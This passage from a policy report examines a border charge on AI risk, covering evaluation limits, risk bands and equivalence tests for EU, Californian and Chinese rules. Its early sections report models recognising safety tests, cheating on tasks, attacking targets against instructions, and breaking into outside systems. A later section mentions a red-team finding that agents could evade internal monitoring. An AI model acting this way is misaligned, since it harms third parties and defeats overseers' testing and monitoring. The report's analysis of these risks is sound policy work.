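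Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results from its software tools as fabricated. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may attack a target that it would leave alone on the real internet. AISI still counts such attacks as breaches of the model's instructions, but the 32% rate may overstate how often GPT-6 Astra would make them in real use. Because recognition can make a model look either better or worse than it is, officials can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

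Asking a model how it would behave cannot replace observing what it does. AISI edited Mythos 5's notes on its task to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person with no part in the test. When asked, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When AISI let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every run. After AISI added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

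Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognize safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). More realistic tests can partly solve this problem. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describes scenarios that none of the models tested could reliably tell from real use. But that result is from April, and any new generation of models might be able to tell the difference.

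### Training toward the test

A tax would make these problems worse by attaching money to the score. Faivre and Cen's warning about benchmarks applies more strongly when a better score saves $15 million a year. A developer could train its model to behave well in situations that resemble the official test without making it much safer elsewhere.

Keeping test questions secret helps, but a tax authority may find that hard to do. A company that receives a $40 million bill will want to see the evidence and may have a right to challenge it in court. Officials could publish old questions and write new ones each year, but that would make one year's results harder to compare with the next.

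Detecting cheating is the easier part of the job. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching models that cheat on programming tasks and checked them against human reviewers. An AI judge that read the model's work was highly effective in clear cases. Hidden extra tests of the finished program added very little. An official test could use such judges, with people reviewing the disputed cases.

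Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. That may be acceptable for a public ranking, but it would be much harder to accept if governments used the company's scores to decide who paid tax.

### Harms too rare to count

The worst outcomes may never appear in a test. After finding that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of model activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million for closer review. The search found four incidents, all already known to the company, and no others as serious. A much smaller search could easily have led officials to conclude that the rate was zero.

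Ruling out rare failures by testing takes many trials. If something doesn't happen in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. A model that never cheated in 125 runs could still cheat 2.4% of the time. By the same rule, officials would need about 300,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to show that the yearly chance of one is below one in 100,000.

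Reports from users don't reliably show how risky a model is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which an AI classifier rated 121, or 3.4%, as severe. The complaints are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so the collection can't give a rate of harm. A popular model will attract more complaints than a dangerous one that few people use. The reports are more useful for suggesting what to test next.

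### What compliance costs

The available figures give little support for basing a credit on what developers spend on compliance, even though that spending is easier to document than harm. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the rules would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. That estimate covers systems used for purposes such as hiring, not the most powerful general-purpose models, for which EU lawmakers added duties later. No comparable official estimate appears to exist for a frontier developer under those duties or under SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

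We can still get a sense of scale. Suppose complying with such rules costs the developer in our example $30 million a year in staff and outside testing. A tenth of this, $3 million, is attributable to its sales in the importing country. Deducting that $3 million would lower the border charge from $40 million to $37 million. The true cost could be several times higher without changing the result much.

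The developer would also struggle to show which of its costs came from its home jurisdiction's rules. Several leading companies published safety plans before any law required them to. The AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever their developers are based, so an American company may run one safety program to meet EU rules, California rules and its customers' demands. Splitting the cost between them would be mostly guesswork. A record of spending also doesn't show how much harm the spending prevented, which is what the charge is supposed to measure.

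### A few risk bands

The most practical approach is to put each model into one of a few risk bands, with a default value for the expected harm in each. Capability tests would decide how high a band a model could start in. Good results on safeguards and behavior, along with a clean incident record, could then move it to a lower band. The bands and values below are invented. The last column assumes the developer has already paid $10 million of risk tax at home on its $500 million of sales in the importing country.

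| Band | Default harm per $100 of sales | Charge before credit | Charge after credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $2 | $10 million | None |
| Middle | $5 | $25 million | $15 million |
| High | $8 | $40 million | $30 million |

Suppose the model causes $5 of harm per $100 of sales and belongs in the middle band. If officials wrongly put it in the high band, its developer pays $30 million instead of $15 million. If they put it in the low band, the developer pays nothing. The error is $15 million either way, but the credit makes it larger relative to the bill. Wrongly putting the model in the high band doubles the charge with the credit, but would raise it by 60% without the credit.

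More bands would make each mistake smaller but more common, because the tests can't distinguish between models with similar risk. Three to five bands is probably sensible. The importing country should use the same bands for its own developers. Then, if all the default values were twice as high as the true harm, everyone would pay too much, but neither domestic nor foreign developers would gain an advantage. Ranking one model incorrectly against another does more damage to competition.

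Developers should have the right to prove that their models cause less harm than the default figure. That default should then be high, for the same reason that the default foreign tax should be low. Suppose the middle band covers models that cause between $3.50 and $6.50 of harm per $100 of sales. One developer's model causes $4 and another's causes $6. If the default is $5, the first developer will prove its lower figure, and the second will accept the default and pay too little. If the default is $6, the second will pay the correct amount, and the first can still reduce its bill.

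Proof should mean that even the unfavorable end of the error range meets the requirement. If the low band required a cheating rate below 6%, Claude Opus 5.5 would qualify on its measured rate of 4.1% but fail on the upper end of its interval, 7.8%. Roughly four times as many test scenarios would halve the interval and, if the measured rate stayed the same, bring the upper end just under 6%. The developer could pay for the extra tests, as long as someone else chose the scenarios and ran them. With $15 million a year at stake, the tests would often be worth the expense.

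## How would an importing country decide that a foreign regime is equivalent?

Testing every foreign model is slow and expensive, and tests reveal little about rare disasters. An importing country might prefer to examine the rules that foreign developers work under and make one decision for a whole jurisdiction. This is an equivalence determination, a formal decision that a foreign regime is effective enough to earn a credit or exemption.

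A border charge based on a model's measured harm already reflects the safeguards that foreign rules require. Recognizing a foreign regime as equivalent is therefore most useful for models that officials haven't measured and dangers they can't measure, and the natural way to credit the regime is to lower the default value. In the earlier example, lowering the default from $8 of harm per $100 of sales to $5.50 cuts the developer's charge from $40 million to $27.5 million.

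### From application to withdrawal

Governments already make such decisions about data protection, finance, carbon prices and corporate taxes. A procedure for AI could have six steps.

1. A foreign government applies, or the importing country starts a review itself.
2. The importing country publishes its criteria before it looks at any applicant.
3. Officials collect evidence. The text of the law is the easy part, and they also need inspection reports, records of penalties and interviews with the foreign regulator's staff.
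4. They send the applicant a draft decision with reasons and let it respond.
5. The final decision sets conditions, such as which models it covers and when it expires.
6. Officials review the decision regularly and withdraw the credit if the regime weakens.

The United States does something like the fourth step for shrimp imports, which it restricts to protect sea turtles. As the WTO Appellate Body noted in 2001, if a country seems to fall short, the State Department explains why, suggests what the country could do and invites more information. By contrast, foreign countries have no right to an EU assessment in finance, according to Papaconstantinou (2019) in *The GATS and Financial Regulation*.

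When the EU decides that a foreign jurisdiction's data protection is adequate, EU law requires a review of that decision at least every four years. That would be too slow for AI, since four years ago OpenAI had only just released ChatGPT. A yearly review, with an extra one whenever the foreign jurisdiction changes its law, seems more sensible.

### American data rules and the European court

EU law restricts transfers of personal data to other countries, but the European Commission can lift the restrictions with an adequacy decision. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining data adequacy*, defines such a decision as a finding that a country, territory, sector or international organization protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to EU law.

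The European Commission approved two arrangements for data transfers to the United States, Safe Harbor in 2000 and Privacy Shield in 2016. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems challenged both, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down the first in 2015 and the second in 2020. The court held that American surveillance practices did not meet European standards for privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

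The current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023 and covers only American companies that sign up to its rules. In September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to it by the French politician Philippe Latombe. He has appealed, asking the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision, according to the notice on EUR-Lex. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, notes that Latombe sued to annul the decision directly, so he also had to prove that it affected him.

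A newer threat to the framework is the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the framework against companies, cannot be independent of the president. Schrems's organization, noyb, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the ruling has major implications for these transfers. Schrems announced a new lawsuit in July (Rath 2026, *Datentransfers in die USA*). But EU and US officials said at a conference in November that the ruling does not endanger the framework (Duball 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

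The Commission has approved American data protection three times, and the court has overruled it twice. European businesses depend heavily on American technology companies, so the Commission has had strong commercial and diplomatic reasons to approve it. A country that depends on American AI would face the same pressure. It should let courts annul an equivalence determination and let rival developers and victims of AI harm bring the case. The *Slaughter* dispute also shows that a foreign regime can change in an important way while the rules for companies stay the same.

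### Clearinghouses and stock exchanges

A clearinghouse stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract and covers the loss if one of them defaults. Before the EU recognizes a foreign clearinghouse, the Commission applies a three-part test to its home country, which Papaconstantinou sets out:

- clearinghouses there must comply with legally binding requirements equivalent to the EU's;
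- they must be under effective supervision and enforcement on an ongoing basis;
- the country must have an equivalent system for recognizing foreign clearinghouses.

The EU's securities regulator compares the foreign rules with the EU's line by line. It advised on the American rules in 2013, but the Commission didn't approve them until March 2016, after a long dispute over how much collateral clearinghouses must collect. The approval was conditional on American clearinghouses showing that their internal rules met certain standards on collateral, and each clearinghouse still needed separate recognition from the EU regulator.

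Jonathan Hill, a former EU commissioner for financial services, acknowledged that "competitive pressures and political reality influence how people think about the equivalence process." In the clearest example, the Commission recognized Swiss stock exchanges in December 2017 for only one year and tied renewal to progress on a broader Swiss-EU treaty. The talks stalled, and after one short extension the recognition lapsed in June 2019, although Swiss trading rules were no worse than before.

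The third part of the clearinghouse test is also partly political, because it makes recognition depend on what European firms get in return. An importing country might likewise demand that other countries credit its own AI rules, but that demand shouldn't be part of a safety test because meeting it wouldn't make any foreign model safer. Papaconstantinou also finds that the EU's approach could reduce smaller countries' access to its market.

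### A carbon price that must be linked

The EU's carbon border charge, CBAM, has the strictest test of the four. A country outside the EU carbon market is exempt only if it fully links its own carbon market to the EU's. To link, it needs a compulsory system with an absolute cap on emissions. Switzerland is the only country that has linked its market, according to Lydgate (2023), in *Climate Equivalence and International Trade*. Its agreement with the EU took effect in 2020.

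This test leaves fairly little room for favoritism, because companies in linked markets face the same carbon price. The test also excludes countries that tax or regulate carbon instead. After Britain left the EU carbon market at the end of 2020, its carbon price at first stayed close to the EU's, but a similar price alone doesn't earn an exemption. Magnaghi objects in *The CBAM Regulation and US BCA proposals* that even the poorest countries must meet EU standards to qualify.

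Lydgate compares linking with two alternatives. Countries could agree on methods of measurement and a minimum standard or price, or they could promise the same results, such as net zero emissions by 2050. She considers the first alternative the most feasible and warns that shared promises may attract countries with no real commitment. But agreeing on measurement is hard even for carbon. Lydgate cites a finding that a ton of Californian steel is counted as producing more than three times the emissions of a ton of European steel, because the two carbon markets calculate emissions differently.

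Two countries would have the AI counterpart of a linked market if they taxed expected harm at the same rate, used the same risk bands and accepted each other's assessments. It would then make sense for them to exempt each other's developers from border charges. A safety standard alone shouldn't earn an exemption, because any harm that remains under the standard is untaxed.

### An exemption written for one country

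Under the global minimum tax, large multinational companies are meant to pay at least 15% on their profits in every country where they operate. If a company pays less in one country, other countries can collect the difference as a top-up tax. The United States has its own minimum taxes, which are designed differently, so someone had to decide whether to treat them as equivalent.

On January 5, 2026, the OECD, which hosts the negotiations, announced that 147 countries and jurisdictions had agreed on a "side-by-side" arrangement (RegFollower, 2026). A national system qualifies if it has similar policy objectives, overlapping scope and a complementary policy impact, according to Grant Thornton's summary. Under the formal criteria, the country must tax both domestic and worldwide income in an eligible way and must credit the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned within their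 borders (Mayer Brown, 2026). It must also have enacted its system before 2026, unless a special procedure allows a later date.

The United States was the only country on the approved list in January. BDO's *OECD Releases Guidance on Side-by-Side System* states that the exemption was written to fit the American system, and that other countries' systems would be assessed by mid-2026. Despite the exemption, American companies still owe top-up taxes to the countries where they earn the profits (EY, 2026).

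Politics influenced this decision more than any of the others. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries whose taxes it regarded as unfair. That June the G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies, and Congress dropped the tax. The detailed criteria came half a year later. Critics quoted by RegFollower call the result a carve-out for powerful multinationals.

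The United States would probably bargain the same way over a border charge on AI. Publishing the criteria before anyone applies wouldn't prevent this, but it would make a special favor easier to spot. "Similar policy objectives" is also a weak test for AI safety, since almost every government can claim to want safe AI.

### What trade law allows

The shrimp dispute produced the main WTO rulings on when a country may judge foreign rules. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that didn't require their boats to use a device that lets turtles escape from nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body objected that the United States was demanding essentially the same program as its own without considering whether it suited conditions elsewhere. The United States then changed its guidelines to accept any comparably effective program.

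Malaysia complained that this still imposed American standards on other countries. In 2001 the WTO Appellate Body sided with the United States, reasoning that a requirement of comparable effectiveness leaves exporting countries enough freedom to choose a program that suits them. The guidelines had to be flexible enough for the United States to consider conditions in any exporting country, but they didn't need special provisions for each country. The United States also had to keep making serious, good-faith efforts to reach an international agreement, though it didn't have to succeed.

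By inference, an importing country could require foreign AI rules to achieve as much as its own, but it shouldn't insist on the same tests or the same kind of regulator. It should also offer talks to every country whose developers would pay the charge.

These rulings concern goods, but AI services probably fall under the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS)* (1994). Article II requires a country to treat services from any member no less favorably than like services from any other country. Charging Japanese developers less than Brazilian ones would conflict with Article II unless another article allowed it.

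Article VII, on recognition, is the obvious candidate because it lets a country recognize requirements that a supplier has met abroad, either by agreement or on its own initiative. The country must give other members an adequate chance to show that their requirements deserve recognition too, and must not use recognition to discriminate. Cantore notes in *How Does it Feel to Be on Your Own?* that the article seems to let a country recognize some members' standards and not others', as long as it doesn't abuse this freedom.

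However, Article VII covers the "authorization, licensing or certification of services suppliers", and a border charge is none of these. If the importing country required a safety license for every powerful model, it could recognize foreign compliance when granting the license, but it is doubtful that it could also lower the charge on that basis.

The importing country might have to rely on the exceptions in Article XIV, which begins with much the same words that the Appellate Body interpreted in the shrimp case. But the United States won that case under an exception for conserving natural resources, which the services agreement lacks. The importing country would have to show that its measure was necessary to protect life, health or public order. The public order exception applies only if there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A risk of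 engineered pandemics might meet that standard more easily than a risk of ordinary fraud.

Article XIV also permits unequal treatment that results from an agreement to avoid double taxation. Two countries that both tax AI risk could perhaps use such a treaty to protect the credit for taxes already paid. A safety standard would be much harder to fit into a tax treaty.

These limits are all weaker than they look. Lydgate thinks exempting whole countries from a carbon border charge is overwhelmingly likely to breach the goods agreement's equal-treatment rule, so such exemptions would have to be justified under the agreement's exceptions. But a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions. Retaliation is probably a more immediate danger than losing a case.

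### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed plan for tying market access to foreign AI rules. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions advanced chips.

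To earn a certificate, a country would have to adopt the minimum international standards and show that it can enforce them. One version would require licenses for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for the companies that train them and for data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The model threshold is a tenth of the one in the EU's AI Act.

The plan borrows heavily from aviation, where a United Nations agency sets safety standards and audits countries. The American aviation authority also assesses countries itself. It judges how well a government oversees its airlines and leaves that government to check the individual airlines. If a country doesn't meet the international standards, the authority can bar that country's airlines from the United States.

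Trager and colleagues prefer to certify jurisdictions partly because each government would inspect its own companies, so foreign inspectors wouldn't learn how to build the most advanced models. Countries too small to run a regulator could ask the new organization to monitor companies for them. Certification could also require each country to write the import restrictions into its own law. Enforcement would then continue by default, without governments having to agree to punish each violator. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch and might unravel if a few large markets left.

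The proposed import ban is so broad that, read literally, it could cover a car whose engineers used an uncertified model. A border charge on AI services is narrower, and it can rise or fall with the quality of foreign rules.

More than three years later, no such organization appears to exist. The plan has had more influence on scholars, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites it. Governments have cooperated more on testing. In 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Joint tests could provide evidence for an equivalence determination, but market access didn't depend on the o1 test.

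### Do AI laws recognize foreign rules?

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets some foreign bodies inspect AI systems but doesn't accept foreign rules in place of its own. Under Article 39, testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU may carry out the outside checks that some high-risk systems need, but they would apply EU law. General-purpose models don't go through such checks, and a foreign developer that sells one in the EU has the same safety duties as a European developer.

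California's SB 53 comes closer to an equivalence rule. The state's emergency services office may designate a federal rule on reporting serious AI incidents if that rule is at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then meet the state's reporting duty by following the federal rule. The provision covers only incident reports and American federal rules. No AI law appears to give general recognition to another country's safety regime.

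Some rules are also impossible to assess from outside. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out military AI because governments often regulate it through unpublished documents, and an outsider can't tell whether a rule is unpublished or doesn't exist. An importing country has the same problem, so it should credit only rules it can read.

### A seven-part test

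An importing country could judge a foreign regime by seven criteria. The table applies them to the EU's AI Act and SB 53, the two laws whose duties the criteria draw on.

| Requirement | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The rules bind in law | Yes | Yes, but developers write their own safety plans |
| They cover the most capable models | Yes | Yes, with the main duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue |
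| They address severe harm | Yes, as "systemic risk" | Yes, including incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people |
| They require independent evaluation | Partly: developers must test, and the Commission may appoint experts | No, developers only disclose their use of outside evaluators |
| Regulators use the penalties | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but a short record | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, but a short record |
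| They apply to exported services and internal use | Weakly: the duties depend on sales in the EU, and purely internal use is largely outside | Mostly: the duties don't depend on where customers are, and they cover internal use |
| The importing country can check | Possibly, under a confidentiality agreement | Only through published documents |

The first and fifth requirements follow the EU's test for clearinghouses, which requires binding rules and effective enforcement. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, similarly checks what a country's system achieves. Trager and colleagues suggest judging AI regimes the same way.

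Even a large maximum fine has little effect if no regulator imposes it, and a small one may not deter anyone. In the example, the equivalence determination saves a developer $12.5 million a year, so a developer that broke SB 53 once and paid the maximum $1 million would still save $11.5 million that year. The importing country should therefore withdraw the credit from any developer that breaks the rules it is based on.

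The test covers internal use because a model can do damage before its developer sells access to it, for instance by escaping control during research. Exported services need a separate check because a government might protect its own residents but let its developers sell more dangerous versions abroad.

Neither law clearly passes all seven parts. The AI Act is weak on internal use, and SB 53 doesn't require independent evaluation. If two of the most advanced AI safety laws fall short, a strict pass-or-fail test would probably reject nearly every country, including China and the Gulf states.

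### All or nothing, or part of the credit?

A yes-or-no decision is easy to announce and for developers to understand, but it makes a lot of money depend on one judgment. A government that met six of the seven requirements would get nothing and would be tempted to bargain over the seventh, while one that met only two would have little reason to add a third.

Graded credits reward each improvement, but just adding up points would be a mistake, because a regime could score six out of seven without enforcing its rules. Four requirements should be essential: the rules bind in law, regulators use the penalties, exported services are covered, and the importing country can check. If any one is missing, officials have no good reason to believe the rules made the imported service safer. The other three could then determine the size of the credit, as in this invented scale for a model whose own harm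 officials haven't measured.

| Foreign regime | Default harm per $100 of sales | Charge on $500 million of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an essential requirement | $8.00 | $40 million |
| Meets the essentials but leaves all evaluation to developers | $7.00 | $35 million |
| Meets all seven requirements | $5.50 | $27.5 million |

The scale for rating foreign regimes should have only a few levels, because officials can't judge foreign laws precisely and each extra level gives governments something else to dispute. A credit for rules on one type of harm should reduce only the charge for that harm, just as foreign tax credits are often limited to the same type of income.

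### Recognizing a country or a developer

Assessing a whole country takes less work than assessing each developer, and it rewards the country's government for passing a law. A developer's home regulator can also demand documents that the developer would never give the importing country's tax office. But the quality of a country's rules is a poor guide to any one developer. In Gray Swan's cheating tests, the best and worst models both came from the United States.

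The shrimp dispute raised the same issue, which the legal scholar Howse discusses as a choice between certifying countries and certifying shipments. The original American ban excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat that caught it had used the turtle device, and the Appellate Body criticized this in 1998. The revised guidelines let such shipments in. An American trade court then ruled that the guidelines broke US law, but an appeals court reversed it in 2002.

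By analogy, a careful AI developer in a country with weak rules should have a way to prove its own compliance. For American developers, this may be the only option if Congress passes no suitable law.

Certifying shipments also allows reshuffling, since a fishing company could use its turtle-safe boats to catch shrimp for the American market and its other boats for everyone else. An AI developer should therefore have to prove that the whole company complies, including its internal research.

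Developer-level credits might also weaken the pressure for national laws, because the most careful companies have less need to ask their government for binding rules if they can earn a credit alone. But once they have paid for strict precautions, they may want the law to impose the same costs on their rivals.

The EU's clearinghouse rules suggest a way to combine country-level and developer-level checks. The importing country would first decide whether the foreign regime is equivalent, and each developer would then confirm that it follows the rules. Developers from countries without an equivalence determination could still apply individually, but they would need much stronger evidence.

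### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 the two leading American developers began letting outsiders examine their work closely. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Its post *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares the six to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee for regulators. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

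OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organizations to delay publication, as it explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

An earlier project suggests how much this kind of access can reveal. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI also wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. An official who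 read only OpenAI's published safety plans would probably have missed these gaps.

The work was also cheap compared with the credits it could earn. Even if a full assessment took ten people a year and cost $5 million, a developer that saved $12.5 million at the border would have good reason to pay for it.

These arrangements aren't yet a sound basis for deciding who pays the border charge. The developers chose the evaluators, agreed to the terms and could presumably end the access. The evaluators were looking for safety problems, not certifying compliance with any government's test. An importing country would need to approve the evaluators itself, see the findings that companies redact from public reports, and cancel the credit if a developer withdrew access.

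The home government might object to that. Trager and colleagues expect countries with leading AI companies to resist sharing technical secrets, and warn that monitoring foreign companies directly would be controversial. As a compromise, an evaluator that both governments trust could keep the technical details private and report only whether the developer met each requirement. If the importing country doubted a result, a few of its officials could inspect the evidence at the company under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly shows sensitive intelligence to only a few staff members, who must sign nondisclosure agreements.

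## Would China's rules earn a credit?

China requires developers to assess the security of a public AI service and file it with the government, usually before launch. California's SB 53 has no such check. But the biggest obstacle to a credit is that the Chinese rules protect people in mainland China, while a border charge covers harm from services that Chinese developers sell abroad.

### Binding rules, guidance and plans

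The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven government bodies issued in July 2023 and AGORA provides in English. The measures are binding, despite the word "interim". Providers must use lawful training data, protect personal information, label generated images and video, and stop and report illegal content. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

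Separate labeling measures have applied since September 2025. They require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata.

An amended Cybersecurity Law followed on January 1, 2026. Its new article on AI mostly promises state support for research, training data and computing power, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The law's higher fines matter more here. The maximum fine for an ordinary network operator whose security failures have grave consequences, such as a large data leak, rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about $286,000).

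China's rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists the dangers that prompted them as emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as a significant move beyond China's early focus on internet content controls. The lawyer Zhao makes a similar point in *China's new AI rules* and notes that new documents on AI ethics and AI agents appeared in the same month.

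| Document | Status in December 2026 | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | Binding since August 2023 | Content, training data, privacy |
| Labeling measures | Binding since September 2025 | Marking AI-generated content |
| Basic safety standard for generative AI | Recommended since November 2025, but supports the filing | Tests of training data and answers |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding since January 2026 | Network security |
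| Measures on human-like AI | Binding since July 2026 | Emotional and psychological harm |
| Registration of AI technology exports | Binding since October 2026 | Transfers of technology abroad |
| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft | Transfers of technology abroad |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Apparently guidance | Wider AI risks, including agents |
| Comprehensive AI law | Planned, without a timetable | Data, computing power, algorithms, applications |

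The documents closest to an importing country's concerns tend to have the least legal force. China's frameworks have addressed the loss of control over AI since 2024, with more detail added in 2025, according to Bangkokbiznews' *จีนมองไปถึงวันที่เอไอหลุดการควบคุม เริ่มวางกฎตั้งแต่ปี 2567* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the latest version, from September 2026, extends to AI agents and open-source models. But these frameworks are guidance, and a regulator can't fine a company for ignoring guidance. Nor can it enforce a voluntary promise, such as the one the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and 15 other companies made in Seoul in 2024 to set limits on severe risks.

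China may strengthen its AI law. Caixin Global (2025) reported in October 2025 that work on a comprehensive AI law had stalled. On November 3, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up such legislation, though Caixin notes that the country still has no unified AI law. Officials also plan safety standards that cover AI from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026).

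### What the filing standard tests

The technical standard behind the filing is GB/T 45654-2025, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. But regulators use it when handling filings, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to complete a filing.

The standard lists 31 risks. It sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk and, for some risks, a minimum number of filtering keywords. The totals below are those minimums multiplied by the number of risks in each group.

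| Group | Risks | Minimum test questions | Minimum keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "core socialist values" | 8 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 900 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | None |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | 140 | None |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | None |

A developer needs at least 2,000 questions and 10,000 keywords in all, so it can choose how to distribute the rest. It should update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly. At least 90% of the answers testers sample must be free of all 31 risks.

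An importing country would value a good part of China's rules, because leaks of personal information, threats to mental health and the promotion of terrorism are harmful anywhere. Developers must also check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior, and fix weaknesses in their code. They must monitor for attacks on the model and reassess its safety after major updates. Few governments ask for this much detail. But CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

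The list has no item for loss of control, or for help with cyberattacks or weapons. An official could treat bomb-making instructions as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". But the 90% rule is a poor test for dangers like this. If 20 of 2,000 questions asked for help building a bomb and a model answered all 20, it could still score 99%.

### Five of the seven requirements

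The seven-part test in the previous section starts with whether the rules bind in law, and the generative AI measures do.

China's rules partly meet the second requirement, coverage of the most capable models. China decides which services must file based on their influence on the public, not their capability. The rule covers the leading Chinese chatbots because millions of people use them, but it might not cover a powerful hacking model that a developer sells only to security companies.

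China mostly fails the third requirement, rules on severe harm. The filing standard doesn't address the worst dangers directly, and the frameworks that do seem to be guidance. The draft export controls come closer. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI technology for finding software flaws, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that the aims include keeping AI under human control. An importing country would welcome limits on the spread of such tools, but the controls govern who receives a technology and wouldn't require a model to refuse dangerous requests.

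China only partly passes the fourth test, independent evaluation, though it does better than California. The developer does its own security assessment. Officials can then inspect the service and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms. These officials are independent of the developer, but their government also wants Chinese AI companies to succeed.

The fifth requirement is that regulators use their penalties. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that developers had completed filings for 1,245 services by October 31, 2026. Another 955 applications that call an already filed model had completed a simpler local registration. These totals include 133 filings and 224 registrations added in September and October.

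These numbers show that the system is active, but the agency's announcement omits the number of refusals and withdrawn applications. The check would be little more than a formality if 1,300 services had applied, but severe if 5,000 had. An importing country should ask how many services applied and why any were refused, because refusing a service over its political answers is not evidence of protection against cyberattacks.

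Mills reports that the Cyberspace Administration has also punished apps, including the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI, for breaking the labeling rules. Labels may help prevent fraud that uses faked videos, but an enforcement case about dangerous capabilities would be much better evidence for a credit.

In the earlier example, full equivalence would save a developer $12.5 million a year at the border, more than 40 times the $286,000 maximum fine for an ordinary network operator. But the generative AI measures also let regulators suspend a service in serious cases, which is a much stronger threat than the fine for a company with most of its customers in China. China therefore probably meets this requirement where the harm is domestic.

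### Services sold abroad and models kept in-house

The sixth requirement is coverage of exported services and internal use. Article 2 of the generative AI measures excludes both. It limits the measures to services for the public in mainland China and exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public.

A developer could therefore file a cautious version for Chinese customers and sell a less restricted one abroad. In practice, it may train one model for both markets, and foreign customers would then benefit from some of the precautions, but the measures would not require the developer to keep those precautions abroad.

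The exemption for internal use matters most for loss of control. If a model broke out of its test environment before any customer saw it, the filing system would have done nothing to prevent the escape. The planned standards for AI development could cover such cases if they are binding.

The other laws don't fill the gap in exports. The amended Cybersecurity Law covers more conduct abroad than before, but only conduct that endangers China's cybersecurity. Under the export rules, companies have had to register since October 16 before they transfer any of the listed AI technologies abroad or license their use there. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) lists the main information they must supply, such as the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price, but the list doesn't include safety test results.

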